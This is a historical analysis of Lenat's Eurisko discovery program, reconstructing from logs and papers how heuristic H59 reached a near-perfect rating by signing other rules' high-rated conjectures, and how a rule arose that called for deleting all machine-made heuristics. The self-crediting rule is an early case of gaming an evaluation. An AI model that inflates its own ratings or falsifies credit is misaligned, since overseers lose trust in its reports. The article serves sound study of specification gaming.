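# Self-crediting and parasitic heuristics in Eurisko as early specification gaming

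## How Eurisko rated and credited its own rules

Eurisko was a computer program for making discoveries. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. It started from a small stock of concepts in some field, altered and combined them, and kept the results that looked interesting. Rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided this search. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its concepts, so it could inspect, rate, change and delete them too. Lenat tried it on set theory, chip design and several other fields, and it designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Later catalogues of misbehaving AI systems cite Eurisko for two malfunctions that depended on how it scored its rules. One machine-made rule earned nearly the top rating by putting its own name on other rules' findings,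 and another called for eliminating all machine-made rules.

Lenat wanted a program to discover heuristics because his previous program, AM, had run out of useful ones. AM explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of rules. Greiner (1981) explained in *Overview of EURISKO* that AM kept reasoning in terms of sets after it had moved on to numbers, and that neither AM nor its user could readily change the rules or add new ones. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*, and a program that starts on a new field has no hindsight about it yet. He planned to treat heuristics as another field to explore, using the same methods that had worked on mathematics.

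The plan failed for years, and Lenat attributed the failure to how he had written the rules. In *EURISKO* (1983), the main account of the program, he explained that each heuristic consisted of two blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions. Some blocks were more than a page long, and random edits to code of that size almost always broke it. Over several years he split the blocks into dozens of small pieces, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. After that, a small edit often produced another working, meaningful rule.

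### Units, slots and the agenda

Eurisko stores each concept as a unit, whose named fields are called slots. The unit for the union of two sets, SetUnion, has an IsA slot that lists the classes it belongs to and a Worth slot that holds the number 650. Heuristics are also units. The rule H1, for example, has slots for its conditions (IfPotentiallyRelevant, IfTrulyRelevant), its actions (ThenConjecture, ThenAddToAgenda), an English paraphrase, an abbreviation and a Worth. Each kind of slot also has its own unit, so there is a unit for Worth itself.

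Lenat did not distinguish ordinary rules from rules about rules. Any rule that could modify a concept in number theory could also modify a heuristic or the unit that describes the rating slot.

Eurisko ran three nested loops, each of which selected something, worked on it, and then carried out a post-mortem. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and worked on it for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time. Every topic had an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. The middle loop took the top task (Lenat gives the example "find some examples of prime palindromes") and rechecked the reasons for doing it. If the reasons were out of date, the task's priority fell, and it might drop below the next task and return to the list. The inner loop ran the heuristics relevant to the task.

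Eurisko's post-mortem on a single rule recorded the time and space used and the units created. The post-mortem on a task also covered how many rules had succeeded and whether the task should go back on the agenda. A failed task usually did go back, along with new tasks that might remove the obstacle.

### Worth and MyWorth

Worth is a number from 0 to 1000 that measures how valuable a unit is. By the time of the 1983 paper, Lenat had split this rating in two. Worth measured how good the thing was in its own field, and MyWorth measured how much having a record of it had helped the program.

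Lenat's example is EnergyGun, a weapon in the wargame. Its two ratings, Worth and MyWorth, both began at 500. Tens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to withstand energy guns, and almost every ship then did. Ships with the guns kept losing, and EnergyGun's Worth fell to 100. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, for an unrelated reason. Eurisko had spent some time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, with little result. According to Lenat, MyWorth reflected such things as how compact a unit had been, how little computing time it had wasted, and how many interesting analogies and fruitful modifications it had led to.

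The two numbers are easy to tell apart for a gun, but there is almost no distinction between them for a heuristic, because its only purpose is to guide Eurisko. Lenat refers simply to a rule's Worth. Eurisko had rules for general-purpose methods such as hill climbing, but they seldom produced anything useful, so their Worths were low.

How such a number steered the program is visible in a log from the small hours of 20 March 1981, in which Lenat (1981) preserved some 400 tasks along with fragments of the rules' own code. When H1 proposes work on a unit f, its code sets the priority of the new task by a simple average:

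priority = (Worth of f + Worth of H1) / 2

The printed figures agree with this. Late in the session, H1 had a Worth of 713 and another rule, H5, had 706. Their average is 709.5, and the agenda lists the task of making variants of H5 with a priority of 709. Worth also helped break ties when several rules could run. When H1 recorded a conjecture, its code computed the conjecture's Worth partly from H1's Worth. A highly rated rule therefore produced high-priority tasks and highly rated conjectures before either had been tested.

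The priorities in the log imply that a new rule copied from a parent inherited the parent's Worth unless the edit changed the Worth slot. One such edit gave H1-6, a variant of H1, a Worth of 291 instead of 705, and the follow-up task on H1-6 had a priority of 496. Follow-up tasks on variants that kept the inherited Worth had priorities of 702 or above.

Repeating a reason could also raise a task's priority. On 20 March, a task concerning the squaring function had one reason and a priority of 824. In a second log, which Lenat (1981) began on 24 March, the equivalent task lists the same reason twice and has a priority of 924. Lenat may have changed the code between the logs, but tasks within the second log show the same jump of about 100 for a duplicate reason. In that log, the task of specializing H5 has a priority of 1000, the top of the scale, based on one conjecture "and 15 other reasons".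 The conjectures printed just before it are identical, and they appear to come from H1 and its near-copies, each of which had fired on H5 in turn.

### A credit chain from March 1981

Eurisko also recorded the origins of its units and tasks. A unit's MyCreator slot named the person who had typed it in or the heuristic that had synthesized it, and tasks had a similar entry, CreditTo. These records were meant for induction, so that a rule could detect, for example, that most of what a certain heuristic produced was poor. Greiner noted that AM had already stored the reasons for its actions with their results and could use them to judge which of its processes were productive.

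The log of 20 March contains a short chain of tasks in which H1 operates on itself. H1 is a rule for making more specialized versions of any action whose results are only occasionally useful. In its code, this means that at least one past result has a high Worth, but fewer than a fifth do. At task 17 Eurisko examined H1, found that H1's own results met this test, and recorded this as a conjecture, Conjec-1, which was followed by three more tasks.

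| Task | Priority | Work to do | CreditTo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 703 | Find specializations of H1 | H1 | Rules choose slots of H1 to alter |
| 19 | 703 | Specialize H1 by changing its Abbrev slot | H3, H1 | New unit H1-1 |
| 20 | 702 | Find applications of H1-1 | H4 first | Search for data on the new rule |

In the log, task 18 reads (703 H1 Specializations (Conjec-1) ((CreditTo H1))). The first entry, 703, is the priority. Because f and H1 are the same unit here, the average is H1's own Worth at that moment. The next two entries are the unit to work on and the slot to fill, so the task is to add something to H1's list of specializations. Conjec-1 is the reason for the task, and the last entry names the rule that proposed it, H1.

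Task 19 is a more specific version of task 18. It adds an entry, SlotToChange, which names the abbreviation slot, and a further reason, that this slot was chosen at random. The credit list is now H3 H1, with the newest contributor listed first, because H1 proposed the work and H3 chose the slot. H5, the other rule that worked on task 18, picked several slots at once, and each choice became a separate task with the credit list H5 H1.

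In task 19, Eurisko only deleted two words from H1's abbreviation, a short description for human readers, and stored the result as H1-1. H1-1 had the same conditions and actions as H1. It still counted as a new rule, with H1's rating, and H4 (a rule that looks for instances of newly created units) put task 20 on the agenda to study it.

Copies of this sort multiplied. When Eurisko returned to H1 at task 137, H1 and five variants each proposed specializing H1 again, which made six tasks where there had been one. The log lists 127 synthesized units and 389 tasks on the agenda by the end of the session, when the machine had almost no memory left.

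Rules wrote their own entries in the credit record. H1's action includes code that attaches the list "CreditTo H1" to the task it creates. H5's action reads the names already on a task and puts H5 in front of them. The code that credited a rule was therefore a few words inside the rule itself, in a slot that other rules could edit.

Some edits did change which rule was credited. Task 21 produced a variant, H1-2, with a changed ThenAddToAgenda slot. When the variants later ran, H1-1, H1-3, H1-4 and H1-5 each credited itself for its own proposals, but H1-2's proposal credits H1. That proposal is identifiable because it has "SubSlots" where the others have "Specializations". A later variant, H1-11, had the name H1-2 in its credit instruction. Much later in the log, a task to specialize H5 credits H1-2. The numbering of the conjectures indicates that H1-11 proposed this task, and the task's wording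 rules out H1-2. This attribution is an inference, but a fairly well-supported one. If it is right, randomly replacing one name with another was enough to give a rule credit for a proposal it had not made, and nothing in the log flags the error.

### From credit to rating

The last step was to convert credit into Worth: a rule gained points when something credited to it succeeded and lost points when it failed. In the 20 March log, H1's Worth rose from 703 to 705, then 707, and had reached 713 by task 200, while most of the new units credited to it were slight variants of itself. H7, which looks for examples of concepts that have none, had been credited with about a dozen tasks by task 74, but its Worth was still 700. H1's tasks created units and H7's only filled in data, so the scheme may have rewarded rules for new units and not for tasks as such. This inference rests on only two rules,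 and the log does not print the code that changed the ratings.

Lenat's 1983 paper gives no formula either. It lists what MyWorth reflected but not how much each item counted. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame writes that the papers on the two programs "carefully avoided technical implementation details". The recovered source code is the place to look for the exact rule.

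Lenat also judged the heuristics himself. During the wargame runs he went through the results every 12 hours or so of machine time, weeding out heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he "understood and liked". A high Worth could therefore reflect Lenat's approval as well as a record of results, and the published figures do not separate the two. He credited the tournament win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

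### The surviving evidence

The 1983 paper is the most important source because Lenat, who built Eurisko, describes both malfunctions in it. He submitted it in August 1982 and revised it that October, so he was writing soon after the work. The paper is good evidence of how he designed the program and understood its behaviour. However, he describes each malfunction in only a few sentences and does not include the text of either rule or any trace of them running.

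The logs are direct output from the running program, with its errors and interruptions left in. They show what a credit entry looked like, who wrote it and how Worth fed into priorities. They cannot confirm the later story about H59, the rule that put its own name on other rules' findings, because the original rules in the 24 March log are numbered only up to H15. The logs also predate the wargame units that Lenat describes, such as EnergyGun, which he created in June 1981. Greiner's overview, a draft from the same month as the logs, needs more caution. Much of it describes a system still to come, including a long conversation between Eurisko and a user that he labels imaginary, and he adds that the user was still making almost all the significant changes.

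Eurisko's code surfaced last, because Lenat had said in later years that he had kept no copy. In November 2023, White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found Lenat's old Stanford files in SAILDART, a public archive that had kept them under a password until his death. seveno4's public code repository, *EURISKO*, has a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a working form of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote the program. According to White_Flame, the code needed almost no changes.

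Running the code can settle how parts of Eurisko worked that aren't explained in the paper or the logs, especially how it turned credit into Worth. It is weaker evidence about particular events, because the files from Stanford may not match the version used for the fleet-design runs, which took 1,300 hours on Xerox machines. Eurisko also chose many of its edits at random, so a new run could go on for a very long time without producing the same rules.

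## The heuristic that put its name on others' discoveries

H59, which Lenat described in his 1983 paper, was one of the first rules that Eurisko synthesized. Its Worth soon reached 999 out of 1000. Lenat's team examined the rule but "could not understand at first what it was doing that was so terrific". When they monitored it as it ran, they found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name as "one of the discoverers".

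Lenat does not explain why reading the rule was not enough. One possible reason is that its English description no longer matched its code. In the March logs, an edit usually changed only one slot of a rule, so a copy of H1 with a new action still had H1's description. After several such edits, a rule's description could describe something only a distant ancestor had done.

Just before discussing H59, Lenat describes a bad rule that Eurisko caught and deleted. Eurisko had generalized a heuristic called H12 by changing AND to OR in its first, quick test of relevance. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the full test no more often than H12 did, and the quick test ran no faster. Records of pass rates and running times would not have exposed H59, because it had plenty of occasions to act, writing a name takes almost no time, and every conjecture it put its name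 on had a high Worth.

### Lenat's account and Johnson's

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) almost certainly describes the same rule. George Johnson, a journalist who had interviewed Lenat, wrote it for general readers. The two accounts describe the same trick but differ in the details.

| | Lenat | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the rule | H59 | None |
| Its Worth | Quickly reached 999 | Kept rising |
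| What it signed | New conjectures with a high Worth | New concepts with the highest Worths |
| How it found them | It acted whenever one appeared | It searched the pool of new concepts |
| Where it put its name | Among the discoverers | In the MyCreator slot |

Eurisko stored each conjecture as a unit with its own Worth, and Johnson calls every unit a concept, so conjectures and concepts differ less than the two terms suggest.

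The slot matters more, because the real discoverer lost its credit if H59 overwrote the entry but kept it if H59 only added its name. MyCreator recorded a unit's first maker, which implies one name, and Lenat's printed examples have a single name there, without the parentheses that enclose lists in other slots. To sign a slot like that, H59 would have had to overwrite the real creator's name or turn the entry into a list. "One of the discoverers" better fits a record with room for several names, such as the CreditTo lists on tasks or the Creditors slot, which also appears in the March logs.

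The March code does not settle the matter. When H1 records a conjecture, H1's code creates a unit and fills in an English statement, an abbreviation and a Worth, but no discoverer. The routine that creates units may have added a discoverer, but the log does not include that routine.

Where the two accounts differ, Lenat's is more reliable. He built the program, took part in the investigation and submitted his paper two years before Johnson's article came out. Johnson's account is not independent, since he quotes that paper and adapts his picture of the EnergyGun unit from it. He does not quote Lenat on MyCreator. He may have learned about it from Lenat in conversation, or he may have chosen that slot because he had already explained it to his readers. Johnson says outright that the rule "performed no useful function", which Lenat only implies.

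### Three conditions for self-crediting

H59's trick depended on three features of Eurisko, and without any one of them it would have failed.

Lenat calls the trick a way of "finessing" Eurisko's evaluation mechanism, so a credit entry must have counted towards the Worth of the rule it named. Otherwise H59 would have spoiled the records that other rules used for induction without changing its own rating. Entries could also count against a rule. In Lenat's log of 20 March, fragments of code from a rule called H2, whose abbreviation is "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", look up the Creditors of newly made units and pick out those whose products have led nowhere. H2 would sooner or later have picked out a rule that added its name to everything. This was much less likely to happen to H59, because it added its name only to conjectures with high Worths.

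Rules also had to be able to write in the credit record, because Eurisko normally relied on them to record their own contributions. H5's name belonged on a task that H1 had proposed, since H5 had chosen which slot to change, but the same few words of code would have added the name of a rule that had contributed nothing. Lenat confirms that the rules had full access to Eurisko's code.

Finally, the self-crediting depended on Eurisko accepting an entry without checking whether the rule had contributed. Eurisko had some of the data for such a check in two bookkeeping slots that Lenat describes, ThenConjectureRecord and ThenConjectureFailedRecord, which tracked how often a rule's conjecture-making code had run and how often it had ended in an error. A rule with credit for many conjectures and almost no runs of that code would have stood out. A proper check would have to establish whether the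 conjecture would exist without the rule, not just whether the rule was active at the time, because H59 did run whenever it credited itself. The rules could have edited any such check, which is why Lenat eventually added a small protected meta-level that they could not edit.

### A toy model of the rating

A simple model makes the effect of selective signing easier to see. It is only an illustration: Lenat never published Eurisko's formula, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a rule has a Worth of W, and that each credit changes it as follows:

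credited success: new W = W + (1000 − W) / 5

credited failure: new W = W − W / 5

A success closes a fifth of the gap to 1000, and a failure removes a fifth of the current Worth. For an honest rule that succeeds with probability p, the average change per credit is

p × (1000 − W) / 5 − (1 − p) × W / 5 = (1000p − W) / 5

The average change is zero when W equals 1000p, so the rule's Worth settles around that value. A rule that succeeds three times in ten settles around 300. Its Worth varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 150, but the average still measures how good the rule is.

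If a rule starts at 500 and puts its name only on successes, the second formula never applies to it. Each credit shrinks its gap to 1000 by a fifth, so the gap after n credits is 500 × 0.8ⁿ. Its Worth is 600 after one credit, 836 after five, 946 after ten and 999 after 28. A rule credited only for its own work, with p = 0.3, would need 28 successes in a row to make the same climb, which has a probability of about two in a quadrillion. A single failure at 999 would lower its Worth to 799.

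To get this result, H59 had to choose successful conjectures to sign. If a rule signed every conjecture and three in ten succeeded, its Worth would settle around 300, like the honest rule's. H59 could easily identify the successes because Eurisko stored each conjecture's Worth in the conjecture itself.

A new conjecture's Worth, however, was only a forecast, calculated without testing whether acting on the conjecture would be useful. In H1's code, half of it depended on how close the share of good results was to one in ten, a quarter on H1's own Worth, and a quarter on the Worth of the unit that the conjecture was about. If Eurisko had waited for results before giving credit, some of the conjectures that H59 put its name on would presumably have failed. With one failure in ten, H59's Worth in the model would have settled around 900. A Worth of 999 therefore suggests either that Eurisko counted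 a conjecture's high rating as a success or that failures barely lowered the Worth of the credited rules, and Lenat's account fits both explanations.

He also leaves open whether the discoverers of a conjecture shared the credit or each received all of it. In the second case, other heuristics lost no points when H59 added its name. If two names split the gain, a success would close only a tenth of the gap for each, and H59 would need about twice as many credits to reach 999. The honest rule would also do worse, because its successes would count for half while its failures, which H59 never put its name on, would count in full. With p = 0.3 and H59's name on all its successes, the honest rule would settle around 176 instead of 300.

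### How such a rule could arise

Lenat says that Eurisko synthesized H59 but doesn't say how. The March logs show that random edits could change the names inside a rule's code, including the code that dealt with ratings. In task 23 on 20 March, Eurisko copied H1 and, in the part that sets a new conjecture's Worth, replaced the name H1 with H1-2, a variant it had made two tasks earlier. The copy, H1-3, would then rate its conjectures by H1-2's Worth instead of H1's.

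This edit made almost no difference, because H1 and H1-2 had nearly the same Worth. But the named rule's Worth makes up a quarter of the conjecture's Worth, so naming a rule with a Worth of 999 instead of H1's 703 would have added 74 points to every conjecture.

Eurisko made this edit more than once. In the log that Lenat (1981) began on 29 March, it replaced H1 with H1-1 at the same place in the code. Task 21 on 20 March is less clear, because the log lists a swap of H1 for H1-1 in the slot that writes the credit entry, but the code printed below it still credits H1. Together these cases make it plausible that H59 arose by accident.

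They do not prove it, because H59 needed more than a changed name. It also needed a test for high Worth and an action that wrote its own name into a record of work it had not done. The parts for such a rule were available by the end of March. H1's code already tested whether results had a high Worth. Heuristics could have slots for checking conditions after a task (IfFinishedWorkingOnTask) and for changing the slots of other units (ThenModifySlots). Creditors had its own unit, so rules could examine and alter it like any other concept. But no single edit in the logs combines these parts.

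A shorter route to H59 might have started from H5, which already added its name to tasks that other rules had proposed. An edit that removed the part of H5 that chose a slot but left the part that signed the task would have produced a self-crediting rule. There is no record of such an edit, and the rule would still have had to move from tasks to conjectures. But a random edit could more easily turn a legitimate rule into something like H59 by deleting code than build a new rule from parts.

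A variant heuristic that accidentally put its name on a few good conjectures would have gained Worth, and Eurisko would have copied it sooner and more often. Eurisko also made many heuristics, including more than 300 about heuristics alone, by Lenat's count in *The Nature of Heuristics*. With so many rules and a rating that favoured self-crediting, such a heuristic could arise without anything like an intention to deceive.

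Besides random editing, Eurisko got new rules by generalizing from its own experience. In number theory, it multiplied numbers quickly but took a long time to find all their factorizations. From a couple of experiences like this, it derived the rule that if an inverse function is going to be used at all, it is usually worth looking for a fast algorithm for it. Eurisko could in principle have learned the link between credit and Worth the same way. That would be a more interesting origin for H59, but neither Lenat nor Johnson suggests that this happened.

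A rule's Worth could also jump without any credit. On 29 March, Eurisko made a copy of H19, a rule for removing duplicates, and a random edit changed the copy's Worth from 150 to 814. If Johnson is right that H59's Worth kept rising, H59 did not get its rating this way. H19 marked its own copy for destruction as a duplicate, because it compared new units with old ones on their criterial slots, the ones that defined a unit, and Worth was not among them. So by late March Eurisko had some protection against copies with inflated ratings, but not against changes in how a rule assigned credit. The slots in which H1 rated conjectures and credited tasks were criterial, so variants with edits there passed the check.

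### Name, date and missing code

The name H59 is puzzling. In the March logs, a synthesized rule has its parent's name plus a number, as in H1-1 or H19-4. Only the original rules have plain numbers, and these were still low. The highest among the heuristics Eurisko went through was H12 on 20 March and H19 on 29 March.

If Lenat later used one series of numbers for all rules, H59 dates from the spring of 1981. He added H61, H62 and H63 by hand to manage the wargame's simulated battles. He doesn't date these three rules, but on 4 June 1981 he created the weapon units that he prints, and the tournament took place a month later. The numbers had risen from 12 to 19 in nine days. At that pace they would have reached 59 in mid-May, though an estimate from two points is unreliable.

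Lenat's remark that H59 was one of the first synthesized heuristics suggests an earlier date, because Eurisko was already making variants of its rules when the first March log began. The log's opening banner is dated February 1981, but the unit for the IsA slot dates from April 1979. Lenat also lists ThenConjecture among the slots that Eurisko invented during its work on mathematics, and H1 already had that slot on 20 March. An older version had therefore probably been synthesizing new slots, and perhaps new rules, for some time. The work on mathematics started with fifty heuristics that Lenat and two colleagues had condensed from AM's 243. The number 59 would fit a rule that Eurisko made soon after those fifty, though if so, the numbering must have restarted for the version in the logs.

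Neither date is certain, because Lenat did not use the numbers consistently. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, H1 is a rule for examining what a function of two arguments does when both arguments are the same, which turns multiplication into squaring. That rule is unrelated to the H1 in the logs. Lenat may have numbered H59 only when he wrote the paper. The only firm limit is October 1982, when he last revised it.

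The wargame runs would have been a natural time to notice a rule with a Worth of 999. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons date Lenat's morning checks of these runs to June 1981. They give a small lifeboat that no enemy could hit as an example of an idea the program had undervalued, but they do not mention a self-crediting rule in their account of the runs. Lenat's own rewards probably do not explain H59's rating, because by his account he rewarded rules he understood, and at first he did not understand this one.

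The most serious gap is the missing code for H59. Lenat printed English versions of several machine-made heuristics, but for H59 he only described what it did. The code would show which record H59 put its name on, how it recognized a high Worth and perhaps which rule it came from. Lenat's recovered files are the obvious place to look, although White_Flame notes that the Eurisko files are not clearly separated from the rest. A rule that Eurisko made during a run would be there only if Lenat had saved it, so its absence would prove little. If the unit is found, its MyTimeOfCreation slot should give the date and the task that produced it, and its MyCreator slot should name the heuristic that made it, unless another rule has since overwritten that name.

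## The rules that eliminated other rules

Eurisko routinely deleted units. Each one took up memory, and a new heuristic also took up time because Eurisko tried it on concept after concept. AM already had a rule for forgetting a large, long-unused concept when space ran out. A Eurisko heuristic could have a ThenDeleteOldConcepts slot, just as it could have slots for defining concepts or adding tasks. The second malfunction that Lenat described in 1983, a heuristic that called for eliminating every machine-made heuristic, therefore used an ability that he had deliberately given the rules.

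### Killing a source of garbage

Lenat's log of 20 March 1981 contains part of the code for H2, the garbage-killing rule. During task 118, Lenat interrupted Eurisko and opened the rule in an editor, which printed pieces of its code. The printed code doesn't include the rule's name, but the editor's next message is that he had finished editing H2, so the rule is almost certainly H2.

H2 ran only after a task had ended. Its IfPotentiallyRelevant slot contains the Lisp function NULL, which is false for any unit, so H2 did nothing when Eurisko merely examined a concept. After a task, it went through these steps:

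| Step | Key part of the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check for new units | NewUnits | H2 stops if the task made none |
| Find who made them | Creditors | Lists the rules credited with the new units |
| Keep the barren ones | NULL (Applics A) | Keeps a creditor only if nothing it produced has ever been applied |
| Check the rating | ILEQ, 175 | Continues only if the creditor's Worth is 175 or less |
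| Learn from the failure | HindSightRule | Runs every "hindsight rule" on the creditor |
| Delete | KillUnit C | Deletes the creditor |

The editor printed the rating test twice, once without its left side and once without its number, and the two printings together give the complete test. In the printed code, H2 deletes the creditor, C, but not the useless units that C produced.

A creditor also needed a minimum number of recorded applications, presumably so that one or two bad attempts would not get it deleted. The surviving line breaks off before the number. The creditor also had to be on a list called NewU. The log does not define this list, but if the name is short for "new units", H2 could delete only recent additions, not Lenat's original heuristics.

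The test for barrenness was crude. According to a comment in H1's code, only something executable can have recorded applications. A set such as PrimeNum has examples instead, and Eurisko found 78 of them at task 6. A rule that had invented only sets would therefore count as barren, however interesting the sets were. But one recorded application of one product was enough to save a rule, even if that application had achieved nothing.

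The rating test made up for some of this, because a rule with useful products would usually have had a Worth well above 175. H2's own Worth was 700. H2 also had a ThenCompute slot, whose contents the log does not show. This slot may have lowered the creditor's Worth, since H2's recorded reason for a deletion is "because their Worth has fallen so low". It may have done so by halving, since two halvings would take a rule from 700 to exactly 175, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. A reader could check both this slot and the missing minimum in the version of Eurisko that seveno4 got running.

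A random edit could also lower a sound rule's rating below the limit. At task 151 Eurisko copied H1 as H1-10 and changed the copy's Worth from 707 to 127. H1-10 had the same conditions and actions as H1, but it met H2's rating test before it had done anything.

There is no sign that H2 had deleted a rule by the end of March. H2 had no recorded applications at task 66 on 20 March, and still had none when Eurisko examined it on 29 March. Eurisko may not have kept such records from one session to the next. Even so, the code is much better evidence of what Lenat wanted deletion to do than of how well it worked.

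### Hindsight rules

HindSightRule was a class of heuristics with its own unit. Just before deleting a creditor, H2 ran every heuristic in the class on it, evidently to learn from the failure.

At task 195 Eurisko made another copy of H1, called H1-30, and a random edit changed the copy's class from Heuristic to HindSightRule. H1-30 still had H1's code, which proposes making more variants of a unit. According to Lenat, Eurisko automatically updated a class's list of examples when a unit's IsA slot changed, so H1-30 should have joined the hindsight rules. H2 would then have run it on the next rule due for deletion. If H1-30's conditions held, Eurisko would have added a task to make variants of the rule it was deleting.

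Lenat's published example of what hindsight was supposed to achieve concerns H12', the copy of H12 in which OR had replaced AND. Eurisko had used H12 many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing any operator that had often succeeded. When H12' turned out to be a mistake, Eurisko deleted it and made a few new heuristics, any of which would have prevented H12' if it had existed earlier. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic, another prohibited generalizing a heuristic's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot.

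Most of these prohibitions were too broad because they were based on one bad edit to one rule. Lenat writes that Eurisko allowed for this by giving each only some chance of being followed and keeping detailed records of how they performed. In the end, it permanently kept the prohibition on replacing AND with OR and a variant of the one on IfPotentiallyRelevant slots.

H2's hindsight step may be an early form of this mechanism. The March sessions also had a heuristic called HAvoid, joined by 29 March by HAvoid2 and HAvoid2AND, and these names suggest prohibitions of the same kind. But H2 probably did not delete H12', because H2 deleted rules that had produced useless units, and the trouble with H12' was that it kept passing its quick test to no purpose. Lenat describes a different check that fits better, in which Eurisko used its timing records to detect and correct a rule whose quick test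 ran more slowly than its full test. He says this had happened many times with machine-made rules. A similar check on how often each test succeeded would have caught H12'.

### Deleting duplicates

By 29 March Eurisko was also deleting new units whose criterial slots matched those of old ones. Lenat had found that a large share of its "new" concepts were equivalent to existing ones. Each kind of criterial slot had its own way of matching. Two sets of conditions joined by AND could match regardless of order, while Eurisko could compare two procedures by running both on test arguments. Lenat did not consider this a general solution, but it worked well enough in practice.

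In its first 64 tasks on 29 March, Eurisko made 11 new units and marked four of them for destruction as duplicates. One was H4-1, which differed from H4 only in its scrambled abbreviation. The same duplicate check would have removed H1-1, the copy of H1 with a shortened abbreviation.

The check missed some equally redundant copies. For example, H1-4 differed from H1 only in a number in its ThenPrintToUser slot, which apparently controlled when Eurisko showed the user a message. That slot was criterial, so Eurisko counted H1-4 as a new rule and kept it.

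Deleting a unit also left its pending tasks in place. Eurisko marked Abbrev-1 for destruction at task 34, then looked for examples of it at task 35. It also worked on all the follow-up tasks for the other three duplicates. The one for H4-1 had a priority of 702, among the highest in that part of the session.

Lenat weeded out some rules himself, partly to save time. He occasionally found flawed design rules that Eurisko would have corrected eventually, but only after wasting a great deal of computing time on them.

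### The rule against machine-made heuristics

Lenat describes the second malfunction in two sentences, directly after H59. During a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by Eurisko, a heuristic arose under which all machine-synthesized heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. "Luckily", he writes, Eurisko chose this heuristic "as one of the first to eliminate", and "the problem solved itself".

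He does not give the rule's name, code or date, or explain the experiment. "One of the first" leaves open whether Eurisko had already deleted other heuristics, and which ones.

A second version appeared a year later in Richard Forsyth's *The Expert Systems Phenomenon* (1984), a chapter in a book on expert systems. Forsyth used the story to illustrate Eurisko's ability to monitor itself. In his telling, Eurisko found that human rules tended to be better than its own, so it created a rule to delete any machine-made rule, and that rule deleted itself first. Ralph Kenyon, who transcribed the passage on his website, cites page 13 of the book.

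Unlike Lenat, Forsyth gives a reason for the rule and says it was the very first to be deleted, instead of one of the first. The second change makes a better story and is probably a simplification. Forsyth also begins his last sentence with "Luckily", as Lenat does, which suggests that he was working from Lenat's paper or something close to it. The source of the reason is less clear, because it does not appear in Lenat's paper. Forsyth may have taken it from another account by Lenat or added it himself to explain an otherwise puzzling rule.

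The explanation is at least plausible, because a comparison between human and machine-made heuristics needed only their MyCreator slots and their Worths.

A fair comparison would probably have favoured the human-written rules. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered roughly a thousand new concepts, of which Lenat counted 11 as valuable, specific new heuristics. His interventions may have widened the gap, if Eurisko recorded which rules he removed and which he rewarded.

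But a low average is a poor reason to delete every member of a group. H2 required that the individual rule have enough applications, no useful products and a low Worth, while the elimination rule required only that a machine had made it. Along with the failures, it would have deleted the 11 valuable heuristics and the two prohibitions that Eurisko had learned from H12', which together were the main product of the project.

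The rule could also have come from an existing deletion rule. Lenat mentions that Eurisko could generalize code by removing one or two of the conditions joined by AND. If NewU was a list of units that Eurisko had made, H2 without its tests for applications, products and Worth would have been almost the same as the elimination rule. But removing those tests would have taken several edits, and neither Lenat nor Forsyth suggests that the rule arose this way. Lenat's mention of an experiment fits somewhat better with the rule being a conclusion drawn from records.

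A smaller change could have made H2 dangerous without turning it into the elimination rule. Eurisko's edits often replaced one number with another. If an edit had raised H2's limit from 175 to 900, H2 would have deleted almost any new rule whose products had not yet been applied, including rules as highly rated as H1.

### The order of deletion

How lucky was the outcome? Suppose that there are N machine-made heuristics, including the elimination rule, and that Eurisko deletes them one at a time in random order. The deletions stop when the elimination rule itself goes. It is equally likely to be in any of the N places, so

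chance that it goes first = 1 / N

If it is in place k, Eurisko has already deleted k − 1 other rules. The average of k − 1 over all the places is

average number of other rules lost = (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) / N = (N − 1) / 2

With the elimination rule and the 11 valuable heuristics from mathematics, N = 12. The rule has a 1 in 12 chance of being eliminated first, and Eurisko loses an average of 5.5 of the 11 others. Losing all 11 is as likely as losing none. If "one of the first" means one of the first three, the chance is 1 in 4, and in that case Eurisko loses at most two others.

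The odds are worse with more rules. By task 218 on 20 March, Eurisko had made 42 variants of H1. An elimination rule added to that group would have had a 1 in 43 chance of going first and would have deleted 21 variants on average. Little would have been lost, since most variants were almost identical, so the number of rules deleted is only a rough guide to the damage.

Eurisko may not have used a random order, though. On 20 March it examined H1's first five variants from newest to oldest, H1-5 to H1-1, and it did the same with the five variants it made on 29 March. If it went through the machine-made heuristics in this order, a new elimination rule would have been at or near the front. This would have made its early deletion much more likely than 1 in N, although nobody planned it.

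If each deletion was instead a task on the agenda, with its priority set by H1's formula, the order would have been different. Half of a task's priority would have come from the Worth of the rule to be deleted, so Eurisko would have deleted its highest-Worth machine-made heuristics first. It would have deleted the elimination rule early only if that rule's own Worth was high.

The story also implies that Eurisko made the deletions as separate steps. H2's code goes through its whole list of creditors in a single run. In Lisp, deleting a rule's unit does not normally stop code that is already running, so an elimination rule written like H2 would have deleted itself and then finished the list. For the problem to solve itself, Eurisko must have needed to look the rule up again before each deletion, or at least most of them.

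Even then, only this copy of the rule was gone. Whatever had produced it was still there unless Eurisko deleted that too, and the records in which machine-made heuristics looked bad had not changed, so Eurisko could have reached the same conclusion again. Lenat doesn't report that it did, or mention a safeguard against it.

The rule also had to count as machine-made to delete itself. If a random edit had put Lenat's name in its MyCreator slot, or had added an exception for the rule itself, it would have deleted all 11 other rules in the example and stayed in the program, where it could delete every new heuristic Eurisko made.

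## Protecting the scoring code from the rules it scores

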